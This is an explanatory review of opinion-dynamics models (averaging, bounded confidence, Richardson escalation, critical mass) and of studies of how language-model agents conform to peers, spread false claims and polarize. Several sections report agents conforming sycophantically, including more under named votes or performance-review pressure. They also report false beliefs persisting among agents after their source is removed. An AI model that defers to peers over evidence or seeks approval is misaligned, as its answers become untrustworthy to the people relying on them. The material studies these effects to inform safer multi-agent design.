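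Random links have the advantage even when a single exposure rarely leads to adoption. Suppose everyone has ten contacts and influences them for one round after adopting, with p₁ the chance per round that one adopter convinces a contact. Each new adopter in a random network has about nine contacts left to convince, so the contagion keeps going without reinforcement if 9 × p₁ exceeds 1, which requires p₁ above 11%. If adopters stay influential for five rounds, the threshold drops to 2.3%.

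Wan and colleagues found that, even in the most favourable setting, clustered networks did better by at least five percentage points in at most 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂ they examined. In these cases adoption was rare without reinforcement and very likely with it. The probability with reinforcement had to be almost twice the probability without it, or more, and they note that studies of real people seldom find a ratio above two. Centola's experiment probably fell within the favourable range, because his participants had few contacts and people soon forget an email.

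*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) also finds that contagion spreads faster through random links once the threshold model includes some noise. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* shows that even a low chance of adopting after a single contact is enough for random networks to spread a behavior better than clustered ones. Choosing a network that slows the spread of an error among agents therefore requires knowing how often an agent accepts the error from a single peer. Breaking up clusters should help if agents almost never do this, but cutting long links is likely to be the better choice if they sometimes do.

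### Averaging opinions cannot make a group more extreme than its members

A riot offers a choice between joining and staying out, but opinions come in degrees. The averaging rule used in the example with agents A, B and C comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. If xᵢ(t) is the opinion of member i at time t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j, then:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

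The weights are never negative, and each member's weights add up to 1. If every member can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and each gives some weight to its own opinion, the group reaches a consensus.

That consensus cannot lie outside the range of the starting opinions. Let M be the highest opinion in the group at some moment. Every xⱼ is at most M, so each member's new opinion is at most Σ wᵢⱼ M, which equals M. The highest opinion can therefore never rise, and by the same argument the lowest can never fall. For example, a group whose members all start at +2 will stay at +2.

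The group's *average* can still become more extreme, as it did in Lamm and colleagues' example when the lone dissenter gave way. To rule out plain averaging, researchers have to find members whose final opinions are more extreme than anyone's was at the start.

*Stubborn members.* In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a version in which people remain attached to their first opinion. If sᵢ is member i's openness to influence, from 0 to 1, then:

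xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(0)

For example, two people start at +3 and −1. Each has an openness of 0.5 and listens only to the other. They settle at about 1.67 and 0.33, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 1.33 but never closes. This could reasonably describe agents with personas, since the persona is in the agent's context every round and keeps pulling the agent back toward it. If one member is completely stubborn and all the others are completely open, everyone the stubborn member can reach, directly or through others, ends up agreeing with it, however large the group is.

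*Bounded confidence* models assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Deffuant and colleagues' (2000) model, people meet in random pairs, while in Hegselmann and Krause's (2002) model, everyone averages all opinions within a fixed distance of their own. That distance can determine whether a group reaches consensus or splits into camps. For example, five people with opinions at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 who follow the averaging rule form two camps after two rounds, at 1 and 5.5, if they consider only opinions within 1.5 of their own. If they consider opinions within 3, all five agree on about 2.7 after four rounds.

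Both variations can explain why disagreement lasts, but they still only average opinions, so nobody moves beyond the initial extremes. They therefore can't explain group polarization in which individuals themselves become more extreme.

One candidate is biased weighing of evidence, which Dandekar, Goel and Lee built into the averaging model in 2013. Let opinions run from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely for), with 0.5 as neutral. If a person's contacts have an average opinion of s, the person treats this as a share s of evidence in favour and 1 − s against. But someone who already leans in favour gives more weight to the favourable part. If people give their own previous opinion x and the evidence from others the same basic weight, a simple version of the rule is:

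new x = (x + x·s) / (1 + x·s + (1 − x)(1 − s))

If everyone starts at 0.6, x and s are both 0.6, and the new opinion is 0.96 / 1.52, or about 0.63. After two more rounds it is 0.67 and then 0.72, and it keeps moving towards 1. A group that starts at 0.4 moves towards 0 in the same way, and a neutral group, at 0.5, stays there. Two groups that start close together on opposite sides of 0.5 and talk only among themselves therefore end up at opposite extremes, as Sunstein feared.

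Like biased weighing, new arguments and the wish to stay ahead of one's peers would carry people past the initial extremes. The death penalty experiments that measured attitudes before and after found no polarization, which gives some reason to doubt that bias is the main cause in people. A simple check for agents would be to start a group in complete agreement at a mild position. If the agents only average their views, the group should not move, apart from random variation.

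### When hostility feeds on itself

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson developed a model of arms races in the first half of the twentieth century. Two countries have armaments x and y, and each reacts to the other:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

The left sides are the speeds at which the two stocks of arms change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure what restrains it, such as the cost of its own arms. The numbers g and h represent grievances, which push a country to arm even if the other has no arms. For two quarrelling agents, x and y could stand for how hostile their messages are.

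To see when the race stops, suppose that x rises by one unit for some outside reason. If x stayed there, y would eventually settle l/b units higher. That increase would in turn raise x by k/a times as much, so after one trip around the loop the original unit has produced another kl/(ab) units. If this number is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the race levels off. If it is above 1, each round adds more. The condition for stability is therefore:

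a·b > k·l

In words, restraint must outweigh mutual reaction. The exact derivation gives the same answer. Distances from the balance point, where neither side changes, grow or shrink over time as combinations of e^(λt), where λ takes two values:

λ = ½ [−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

If the square root is smaller than a + b, both values are negative and every disturbance dies away. Squaring both sides of this inequality gives (a − b)² + 4kl < (a + b)², which simplifies to kl < ab.

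In a numerical example, both sides start with no arms, and each has a grievance of 1 and a restraint of 1. Only the strength of their reactions varies. The race is stable when both react with a strength of 0.5 (kl = 0.25) and unstable when both react with a strength of 1.5 (kl = 2.25).

| Time | Arms of each side, reaction 0.5 | Arms of each side, reaction 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 3.44 |
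| 4 | 1.73 | 12.78 |
| 6 | 1.90 | 38.17 |
| Eventually | 2 | no limit |

Whether the race levels off depends only on the product of the two reactions, so a calm party can contain an excitable one. If one side reacts with 0.5 and the other with 1.5, kl is 0.75 and the race still levels off, at 6 for the calmer side and 10 for the other. We therefore cannot tell from testing an agent alone whether it will escalate a conflict, because the result also depends on its opponent.

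In the model, reactions stay proportional however large the stocks become. This cannot hold for messages, because they can only get so hostile. The unstable case therefore shows that a quarrel will escalate, but not how far. Richardson's equations also leave out foresight. Each side responds only to current conditions, whereas a person or an agent may hold back because it expects retaliation.

### Critical mass, and why removing the cause may not undo the effect

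Suppose a population has settled on one way of doing things, but a committed minority always promotes an alternative. In the averaging model, a single member who never changes their mind can win over an otherwise open group. If people instead do what most others do, the minority usually doesn't have much effect until it reaches a certain size, called the critical mass.

A small model shows why this size can be well below half. Let p be the share of a large population that currently uses the alternative, including the committed minority c. Everyone else looks at three random members and copies the majority, so the probability that they choose the alternative is 3p² − 2p³. In the next round:

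new p = c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³)

With a committed minority of 10%, the alternative spreads to about 17% of the population and stops there. With 12%, it slowly spreads to everyone. The critical mass in this model is one ninth, or about 11.1%. If the minority is smaller than this, the few people who happen to meet two supporters of the alternative soon switch back, but if it is larger, they stay long enough to help convert others. If people look at five others instead of three, an unusual sample is less likely to mislead them, and the critical mass rises to about 16.5%.

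In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for such a tipping point in people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on one, confederates of the researchers joined and pushed for a different one. The share of confederates varied by group.

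The tipping point in Centola and colleagues' experiment was about 25%. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with classical stability analysis in economics, which suggests that 51% of a group must start a change. But Centola and colleagues expect the critical mass to differ between settings. Their participants had no reason to prefer one norm over another and earned money by matching their partners. People who care about the issue, or believe that the minority is wrong, would presumably be harder to persuade. Critical masses measured in populations of agents also vary widely.

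If a committed minority of 12% converts everyone in the small model and its members then stop insisting and behave like the others, the new way of doing things persists. At that point c is 0 but p is 1, so everyone who looks at three others sees only the new way and continues with it. Restoring the old way would take a new committed minority of more than one ninth campaigning for it. This persistence of a state after the pressure that produced it has gone is called hysteresis. Because of it, predicting what a population does requires knowing its past as well as the present pressure.

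In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) studied how claims about the next day's temperature spread through simulated populations of 30 language model agents. They gradually increased the share of agents that never gave up the claim, then reduced it to zero. Once all the other agents had accepted the claim, they kept believing it even when that share fell to zero. The gap between the share needed to establish a claim and the share needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claim.

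The experiment used two small models and a single claim at a time, so stronger agents that can check facts may give up a false belief more easily. But if hysteresis occurs in a working group of agents, removing the agent that introduced an error will not eliminate the error, because the remaining agents will keep confirming it to one another. Developers would have to correct many of them at about the same time, along with any shared records that contain the error.

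## How does a single agent respond to what its peers do?

Researchers can measure how an agent reacts to its peers instead of assuming a reaction, as models of spreading among people do. They tell the agent that some number of its peers have accepted a claim, ask whether it accepts the claim too, and repeat the question for every possible number of peers. The agent's response curve plots the probability that it accepts the claim against the number of peers that have. Its threshold is the number of peers at which this probability crosses 50%.

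### Claims, sources and personas

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured response curves for claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They told an agent that k of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the others had not weighed in, then asked for a one-word answer, ADOPT or DECLINE. They didn't need to count answers over many runs, because a language model computes a score for every possible next piece of text before it writes one. If a is the score for ADOPT and d the score for DECLINE:

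probability of adopting = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%.

The curves were S-shaped. The first few peers had little effect, each additional peer had a large effect near the threshold, and the curve then levelled off. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* reports the same shape for agents told what percentage of their peers disagree with them. Of two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority did.

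Banerjee and Moghaddas found that three factors move the threshold:

- *The claim.* One of their two models needed about 2 adopting peers to accept a forecast of 22°C, 5 for 35°C and 10 for 45°C.
- *The source.* The other model accepted a plausible forecast from 3 professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 peers if they were "people known for spreading rumors". (The fraction comes from interpolating between whole numbers.)
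- *The persona.* Agents with a credulous persona adopted even implausible claims from a single peer, and agents with a skeptical one never adopted anything. Only agents with a trusting persona, in between, paid attention to how plausible the claim was.

The threshold also depends on what the agent already believes. When the prompt mentioned a record heat wave, the agent needed many more peers before it accepted a forecast of 22°C.

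Banerjee and Moghaddas then measured the threshold for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas. The sum of a separate effect for each factor explained 92% of the variation in one model and 80% in the other, and a single dimension captured at least 96% in both. They conclude that the three factors act through one quantity, which is how coherent the claim is with the agent's existing beliefs. The result shows that one factor can make up for another, as when an expert source offsets an implausible claim. But it doesn't show that the model computes anything like coherence internally, because three unrelated effects that add up would produce the same pattern.

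Both models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights).

### Two sharers in ten are not the same as twenty in a hundred

Every agent in those measurements had ten peers, but agents in a network have different numbers of contacts. Baumann and Starnini tested whether an agent responds to the number of its contacts who have adopted something or to the fraction who have, as in Watts's model. Their agent ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and played a social media user trying to maximize engagement. They showed it a political post, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated this for 147 values of k, up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

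| Post | Shares if 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares if 1 of 3 contacts has | Threshold with 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 29% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | 34% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 32% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 28% |

The posts differ greatly when an agent has few contacts and hardly at all when it has twenty.

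When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts have shared a post, the agent shares it at most 1% of the time, whichever post it is. When 20 of its 100 contacts have shared the post, the proportion is still 20%, but the agent shares it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

As an agent gains contacts, its threshold falls as a share of those contacts but rises as a number of sharers. With 20 contacts, the threshold is 28 to 34%, or about 6 or 7 sharers. With 152 contacts, it is 8 to 12%, or 12 to 18 sharers. So neither the share nor the number alone explains the behavior.

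### From one agent's curve to a cascade

Baumann and Starnini then simulated cascades among 1,000 agents. A few randomly chosen agents share the post at the start. Every other agent decides anew each time another of its contacts shares, and an agent that has shared cannot take it back. An agent can therefore decline several times and still share in the end. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing when asked with m sharers among k contacts, the probability of having shared by the time there are m sharers is:

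F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent shares with probability 10%, 20% and 40% at its first three opportunities, the probability that it has shared at least once by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%.

From F one can calculate the size of a cascade on any network without further queries to the model. Let ρ₀ be the share of agents that start the cascade, and q the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then:

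q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ qₖ A(k, q)

Here qₖ is the proportion of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares, averaged over how many of its other k − 1 contacts have shared. Starting with q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives the value of q at which the cascade stops.

These predictions closely matched simulations with real language model agents on three kinds of network, including the point at which small cascades became large. Only the police post and, to a lesser extent, one of the migration posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

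Earlier researchers had usually measured one curve and applied it to every agent. To test this approach, Baumann and Starnini averaged their own curves across the numbers of contacts that agents have in a network. On a network with hubs, the averaged curve predicted that 1% of agents or fewer could start a cascade reaching half the population. With the real agents, starting such a cascade took 6 to 15% of them, depending on the post.

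The averaged curve is a poor guide to most agents in this network. Most have three to five contacts, but the average gives every number of contacts equal weight, however rare it is. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the population but 94% of the average, so the averaged curve resembles that of a hub, an agent with many contacts. For the post "Migration must be limited", an agent on the averaged curve becomes more likely than not to share once 20% of its contacts have shared, while the threshold for typical agents is 37 to 46%. An agent with four contacts, one of whom has shared, is therefore above the averaged threshold, but it usually doesn't share.

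The averaged curve can also predict too little spread. On a sparse random network, where agents have two contacts on average, the gun post reached about 73% of the population from a starting share of 1.6%. It spread because agents with three contacts share it 82% of the time after one contact has. The averaged curve puts that probability at 45% and doesn't predict the cascade. Weighting the average by the share of agents with each number of contacts reduces the typical error but doesn't remove it.

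Nor can one correct the error with a factor calculated from the network. To a first approximation, the error in the final size is a sum over all situations:

error ≈ Σ W(m, k) × δ(m, k)

δ is the gap between the measured and the averaged F, and W reflects how often the cascade puts agents in that situation and how much the network amplifies a small change. The amplification is greatest near the tipping point, so whether a post spreads at all is the hardest thing to predict with a slightly wrong curve. The error disappears if all agents have the same number of contacts and grows as those numbers become more unequal.

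The agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f(m, k) describes their decisions completely. This makes the success of the full curve less surprising than the failure of the average. Working agents have much more in their contexts, and the study used only one model and one prompt.

### Following the majority in larger groups

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, examined agents that can see a whole group. Each agent received a list of all the others with the option each one supported, and then chose an option itself. The options were meaningless letters, so there was no reason to prefer either. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to:

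P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and his coauthors call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets. In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says the precision of the match surprised him more than the conformity did.

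Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, an agent chooses that option 55% of the time, which is less than the option's current 60% support, so the majority shrinks. With a β of 3, an agent chooses it 77% of the time and the majority grows. The threshold is a β of 1. Reaching complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a higher β, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

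For most of the models, β falls as the group gets larger, so each has a group size beyond which its agents almost never reach agreement. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Miscounting doesn't explain the weaker models' failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly followed the majority of its peers, yet it picked the more frequent letter from a long and nearly balanced list at least 80% of the time.

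A weaker majority force also makes agents more willing to join a minority. If 20% of the group supports an option, an agent chooses it 3% of the time when the majority force β is 3, and 23% of the time when β is 1. This fits Baumann and Starnini's finding that agents with many contacts share something after a smaller fraction of those contacts have shared it. But the formula always puts the threshold at 50%, so it cannot produce thresholds of 8 to 12%. Those thresholds are probably also due to the instruction to maximize engagement, which gives agents a reason to share.

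A model that prefers one of the options needs another term. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and fitted:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here h is the model's bias towards the first option. If h is 0.3, the model is more likely than not to choose that option once 35% of its peers support it. A large enough majority can still override the bias. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex always settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started out favoring classification by biological sex, nearly all groups settled on that.

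### Conformity in current models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several confederates had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapts the experiment for six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled in a missing word 100 times, for example in a sentence about the "relentless" destruction of the rainforest. It then repeatedly chose from two candidate words and two fillers, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the candidate it chose less often.

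All six models conformed, but how much depended on the word. If the model sometimes chose the word when alone, one participant raised the probability of choosing it by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. The effect of ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model had never written the word, ten participants raised the probability by 30 points when the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and had no effect when it was far in meaning. Increasing the group from five to ten hardly changed the effect in any condition.

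Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could therefore lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, and a model has little reason to defend its choice between two words that both fit a sentence.

A peer's reasons can change a model's answer even when the model has been consistent. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of open-weight models classify texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When the two disagreed, the researchers showed one model the other's answer and explanation and had it answer again. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift), influence was above 0.5 for most pairs. It depended more on which model received the explanation than on which gave it, and a small model could sway a much larger one. In 7 to 15% of cases, depending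 on the task, the receiving model instead favored its first answer more strongly.

### Evidence, approval or instructions?

An agent that conforms to its peers may be using their choices as evidence. It may also be sycophantic, telling its peers what they want to hear, as language models tend to do with people. Or it may be doing what its prompt suggests.

An S-shaped curve cannot settle the question, because an agent that uses evidence sensibly can produce one too. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and its peers judge independently and are right 70% of the time. Each endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, so two endorsements raise the probability to 58%. If the peers are right only 55% of the time, it takes seven endorsements to pass 50%. It likewise took more rumour-spreaders than meteorologists to sway Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents.

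De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that most models follow majorities less in larger groups. These models evidently do not treat each peer's choice as independent evidence. If they did, a majority would be more convincing the more peers it led by. A 60% majority leads by 2 in a group of ten and by 200 in a group of 1,000, so it would be far more convincing in the larger group. However, the models were choosing between meaningless letters, so there was no right answer for the peers' choices to be evidence of.

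Laustsen and colleagues found that the models that answered most consistently on their own tended to be the easiest to sway. This is surprising if consistency reflects confidence, because an agent that weighs evidence should be harder to sway when it is confident. But a model can answer consistently without having good grounds for confidence. Gemma 27B, the most easily swayed model, gave the same label to 92% of the texts in the sarcasm task, although the two labels were about equally common. It was therefore often wrong and may have been right to defer.

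Tasks with a known answer provide better evidence that agents respond to reasons. In El and colleagues' mathematics discussions, agents with the correct answer influenced others more than agents with a wrong answer did, and initially wrong majorities switched more often than initially correct ones.

Testing for approval-seeking requires a different design, in which the peers' information stays the same and only the social stakes change. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a preference and reported that its peers preferred the other fruit. One sentence then specified whether the ballot was named or secret. Naming the ballot gives no information about which fruit to choose, yet four of the six models conformed more when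 it was named. Five conformed more when told that the vote would count in their performance review. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review.

Five models also conformed more when their peers had seen the room and noted its lighting, so the same model can respond to both information and social pressure. Bito and colleagues found that, inside one of these models, the two kinds of prompt changed early processing in different directions. This suggests two mechanisms, but some of the difference could come from the prompts' wording, which also differed. A model that conforms in a named ballot may be reproducing how people behave in such meetings, with no wish for approval.

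An agent's response to its peers can also depend on the prompt. Banerjee and Moghaddas's standard persona told the agent that it tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers" do, unless the claim is clearly false. Part of the S-shaped curve may therefore come from the agent following this instruction. Wording can matter even without such an instruction. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tried five versions of their prompt, and two of them gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, while stronger models changed little. However, obeying the prompt cannot fully explain how agents respond, because Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's models followed the group towards similar words but not towards distant ones, even though only the word had changed.

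One experiment could separate all three explanations. A researcher would tell the agent that its ten peers had all copied their answer from a single source. An agent that weighs evidence should treat the ten endorsements as little more than one. An agent that seeks approval would still have ten peers to please, and should conform more if they can see its answer. If the agent is obeying an instruction to consider its peers, removing that instruction should change the curve.

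## Do groups of agents split into camps or converge?

Researchers have reported both outcomes. In some simulations, agents that start with mostly moderate political views split into two camps, while in others, agents that start far apart end up with nearly the same opinion. In early work, Chuang and colleagues reported in 2023 that agents converged, and a little later Wang and colleagues saw echo chambers form. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the underlying model, in what the prompts tell the agents about themselves, and in who decides which agents talk to each other.

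### Agents that choose their partners

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, simulated 1,000 agents discussing party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. *Nature Communications* published the work in October 2026. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and had no persona apart from an opinion on a five-step scale from left to right. At the start 40% were neutral, and few held extreme views. Each round had three steps:

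1. Each agent writes a short message with reasons for its current opinion.
2. The agent sees the opinion and reasons of one of its contacts, and the software asks whether it would enjoy continuing the conversation. If the agent declines, the software assigns it a random new partner. The agent then writes a message to persuade its partner.
3. Each agent reads the messages from all its contacts and again picks one of the five opinions.

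The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the rest split into left and right camps. By the end, 48.5 to 88.3% of interactions, depending on the issue, were between agents on the same side. Agents became more extreme after contact with more radical agents on their own side. Contact with the other side did not reliably moderate them and sometimes also made them more extreme.

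The left camp was larger. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents with identical opinions, so that neither had a different view to argue for. Some right-leaning agents still switched to the left, but no left-leaning agent switched to the right. The researchers then had agents check whether their messages and opinions were consistent, and rewrite them if not. Two camps still formed, but they were about equal in size. The model's own leaning therefore explains why the camps were unequal, but not why they formed.

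Partner choice explains more. When Piao and colleagues replaced the network the agents had built with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate. Whether the same agents split or mostly agree thus depends on whether they can choose whom they talk to.

The wording of the prompts may also have helped to move agents out of the middle. In the third step, the software asked each agent "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency", which implies that the agent should have a tendency. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, but Frontier's *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (2026), a summary of the published version, reports comparable results with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3.

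After the agents had split over party allegiance, Piao and colleagues tried five ways to reduce the division, each for five rounds. Telling agents to be open to persuasion lowered their polarization score by 11.8%, and sending everyone neutral messages from influential accounts lowered it by 8.8%. Letting agents hear only from moderate opponents lowered it by about 2%. Telling agents to seek out different views or assigning them random partners had little effect. Random mixing could keep two lasting camps from forming, but it hardly dissolved existing ones. This resembles the hysteresis that Banerjee and Moghaddas found for false claims, although five rounds may be too short to tell.

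The score is the average distance from neutral, so a lower score means milder opinions but not necessarily a smaller gap between the camps.

### Agreement on a view that few agents started with

Yazici and colleagues found convergence on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. They placed 20 agents in a fixed network, told each to start out in favor of the topic, neutral or against it, and ran 80 rounds with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinions about Bitcoin fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 315 runs on all eight topics, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083.

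The prompts encouraged this agreement by specifying how much weight agents should give their own views, 80% for self-confident agents and 60% for open-minded ones, with the rest divided among their neighbours. In runs without these numerical weights, the final standard deviation was twice as large, at 0.165.

The averaging rule correctly predicted how quickly the agents would agree. Under that rule, the speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, λ₂, which gives the share of the disagreement that survives each round in the long run. In the earlier example with agents A, B and C, λ₂ is 0.6, and the distance between A and C indeed shrank from 3 to 1.8 to 1.08. The time it takes for disagreement to halve is:

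halving time = ln 2 / (−ln λ₂)

For A, B and C this is about 1.4 rounds. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured closely followed this formula.

But the rule failed to predict what the agents would agree on. It correctly forecast whether they would end up for, neutral or against in 32% of cases, when guessing would get 33% right. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin stayed that way, while groups that started mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval. The network determined how fast the agents agreed, but the outcome depended largely on the model's leaning on the topic.

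In a 2025 study by Cau and colleagues (summarized in Bin Tareaf's 2026 paper *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*), any agent could debate any other, and the agents converged on agreeing with the statement under discussion. Cau and colleagues attributed this to a difference in how readily agents accept and reject arguments, not to flattery.

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* tests whether this also happens in networks where agents mostly meet their own side. In the experiment, 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. At the start, half strongly agreed that it is and half strongly disagreed. An agent moved one step towards its opponent's position on a seven-step scale if it accepted the opponent's argument, and one step away if it rejected the argument.

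Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B mostly drifted to mild or ordinary agreement when the two sides mixed. With as many cross-group links as possible, this happened even when only 10 of the 100 agents started out agreeing. When agents met only their own side, extreme opinions faded slowly and several different opinions survived. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B hardly moved in any network, so a divided population stayed divided, but the division was there before the agents interacted. The Gemma agents started moving only when their prompts also reported how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. With that information, they moved towards agreement in mixed networks, while the two sides stayed apart in segregated ones.

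In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) directly compared the effects of the model and the network connecting the agents. He ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on eight small models and recorded how likely the agents thought certain claims were true. For false claims, changing the network moved a group's final probability by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. The model also had the larger effect in simulations of 10,000 agents, though these used a rule fitted to one-to-one exchanges instead of live models.

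The title of Dhayalkar's paper overstates his result, because he compared fixed networks, such as rings and complete graphs, that did not sort agents by opinion. In the simulations by Cau's and Piao's groups, opinions affected who talked to whom, and the network made a large difference. Whether like-minded agents are linked to each other apparently matters more than the number of links.

### Friendly and unfriendly ties

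Two camps could also persist because agents distrust each other. El and colleagues tested this in 9,600 of their 32-agent groups, where each agent had separate inboxes for friendly and unfriendly connections. They ran each combination of four models, 60 questions and ten networks four times.

El and colleagues described each group with two numbers. The *net opinion* is the average of all opinions, which run from −1 to +1, and the *conviction* is the average of their squares. A group split evenly between −1 and +1 has a net opinion of 0 and a conviction of 1, which means two camps. A group split evenly between −0.2 and +0.2 also has a net opinion of 0, but its conviction is only 0.04, so it is indifferent. Many groups started out indifferent, but conviction then rose for every model and type of question, and consensus became steadily more common. The final share of groups with two camps means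 little, because the researchers set their cut-offs so that consensus, camps and indifference were equally common over the whole experiment.

They explained these outcomes with a version of the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each agent's vote *s* is +1 or −1. Each link *J* is +1 if friendly and −1 if unfriendly. Each agent also has a leaning *g*, which depends on its persona and the question. The social pressure in the group is then:

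E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ gᵢ sᵢ

The first sum counts each linked pair once. Pressure falls when friends agree, when unfriendly agents disagree, and when agents vote in line with their own leaning. Groups tend to move towards lower pressure, but with some randomness. The probability that agent *i* votes +1 in the next round is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = β Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ

β is the strength of social influence. Suppose β is 1 and an agent leans slightly towards +1, with g = 0.5. Two friends vote −1 and one unfriendly contact votes +1. All three push the agent towards −1, so h = −1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −2.5, and the agent votes +1 only 8% of the time.

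This version predicted the agents' votes poorly for some models, because it assumes that unfriendly contacts repel as strongly as friendly ones attract. El and colleagues therefore estimated a separate weight for each type of contact. A positive weight means that an agent moves towards the contact's opinion, and a negative one means that it moves away:

| Model | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics |
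|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.36 |

Agents clearly moved away from the opinions of contacts that the prompt had labelled unfriendly in only one of the eight cases, GPT-4o-mini on politics. That effect was less than a sixth as strong as the movement towards a friend's opinion. In most of the other cases, agents moved slightly towards the opinions of unfriendly contacts.

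An example with three agents shows why this leads to consensus. Suppose A and B are friends, both are unfriendly with C, and none of the three has a leaning. If friendly links have a weight of 1 and unfriendly links −1, the pressure is lower when A and B oppose C (−3) than when all three agree (+1), so the group should split. If unfriendly links instead have a weight of +0.2, the pressure is lower when all three agree (−1.4) than when A and B oppose C (−0.6), so the group should agree.

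Personas can still keep the group divided. If A and B each lean towards +1 with a strength of 1, and C leans towards −1 just as strongly, the split has a pressure of −3.6, while the best consensus has −2.4. Lasting camps among these agents would therefore mainly reflect the opinions in their assigned personas.

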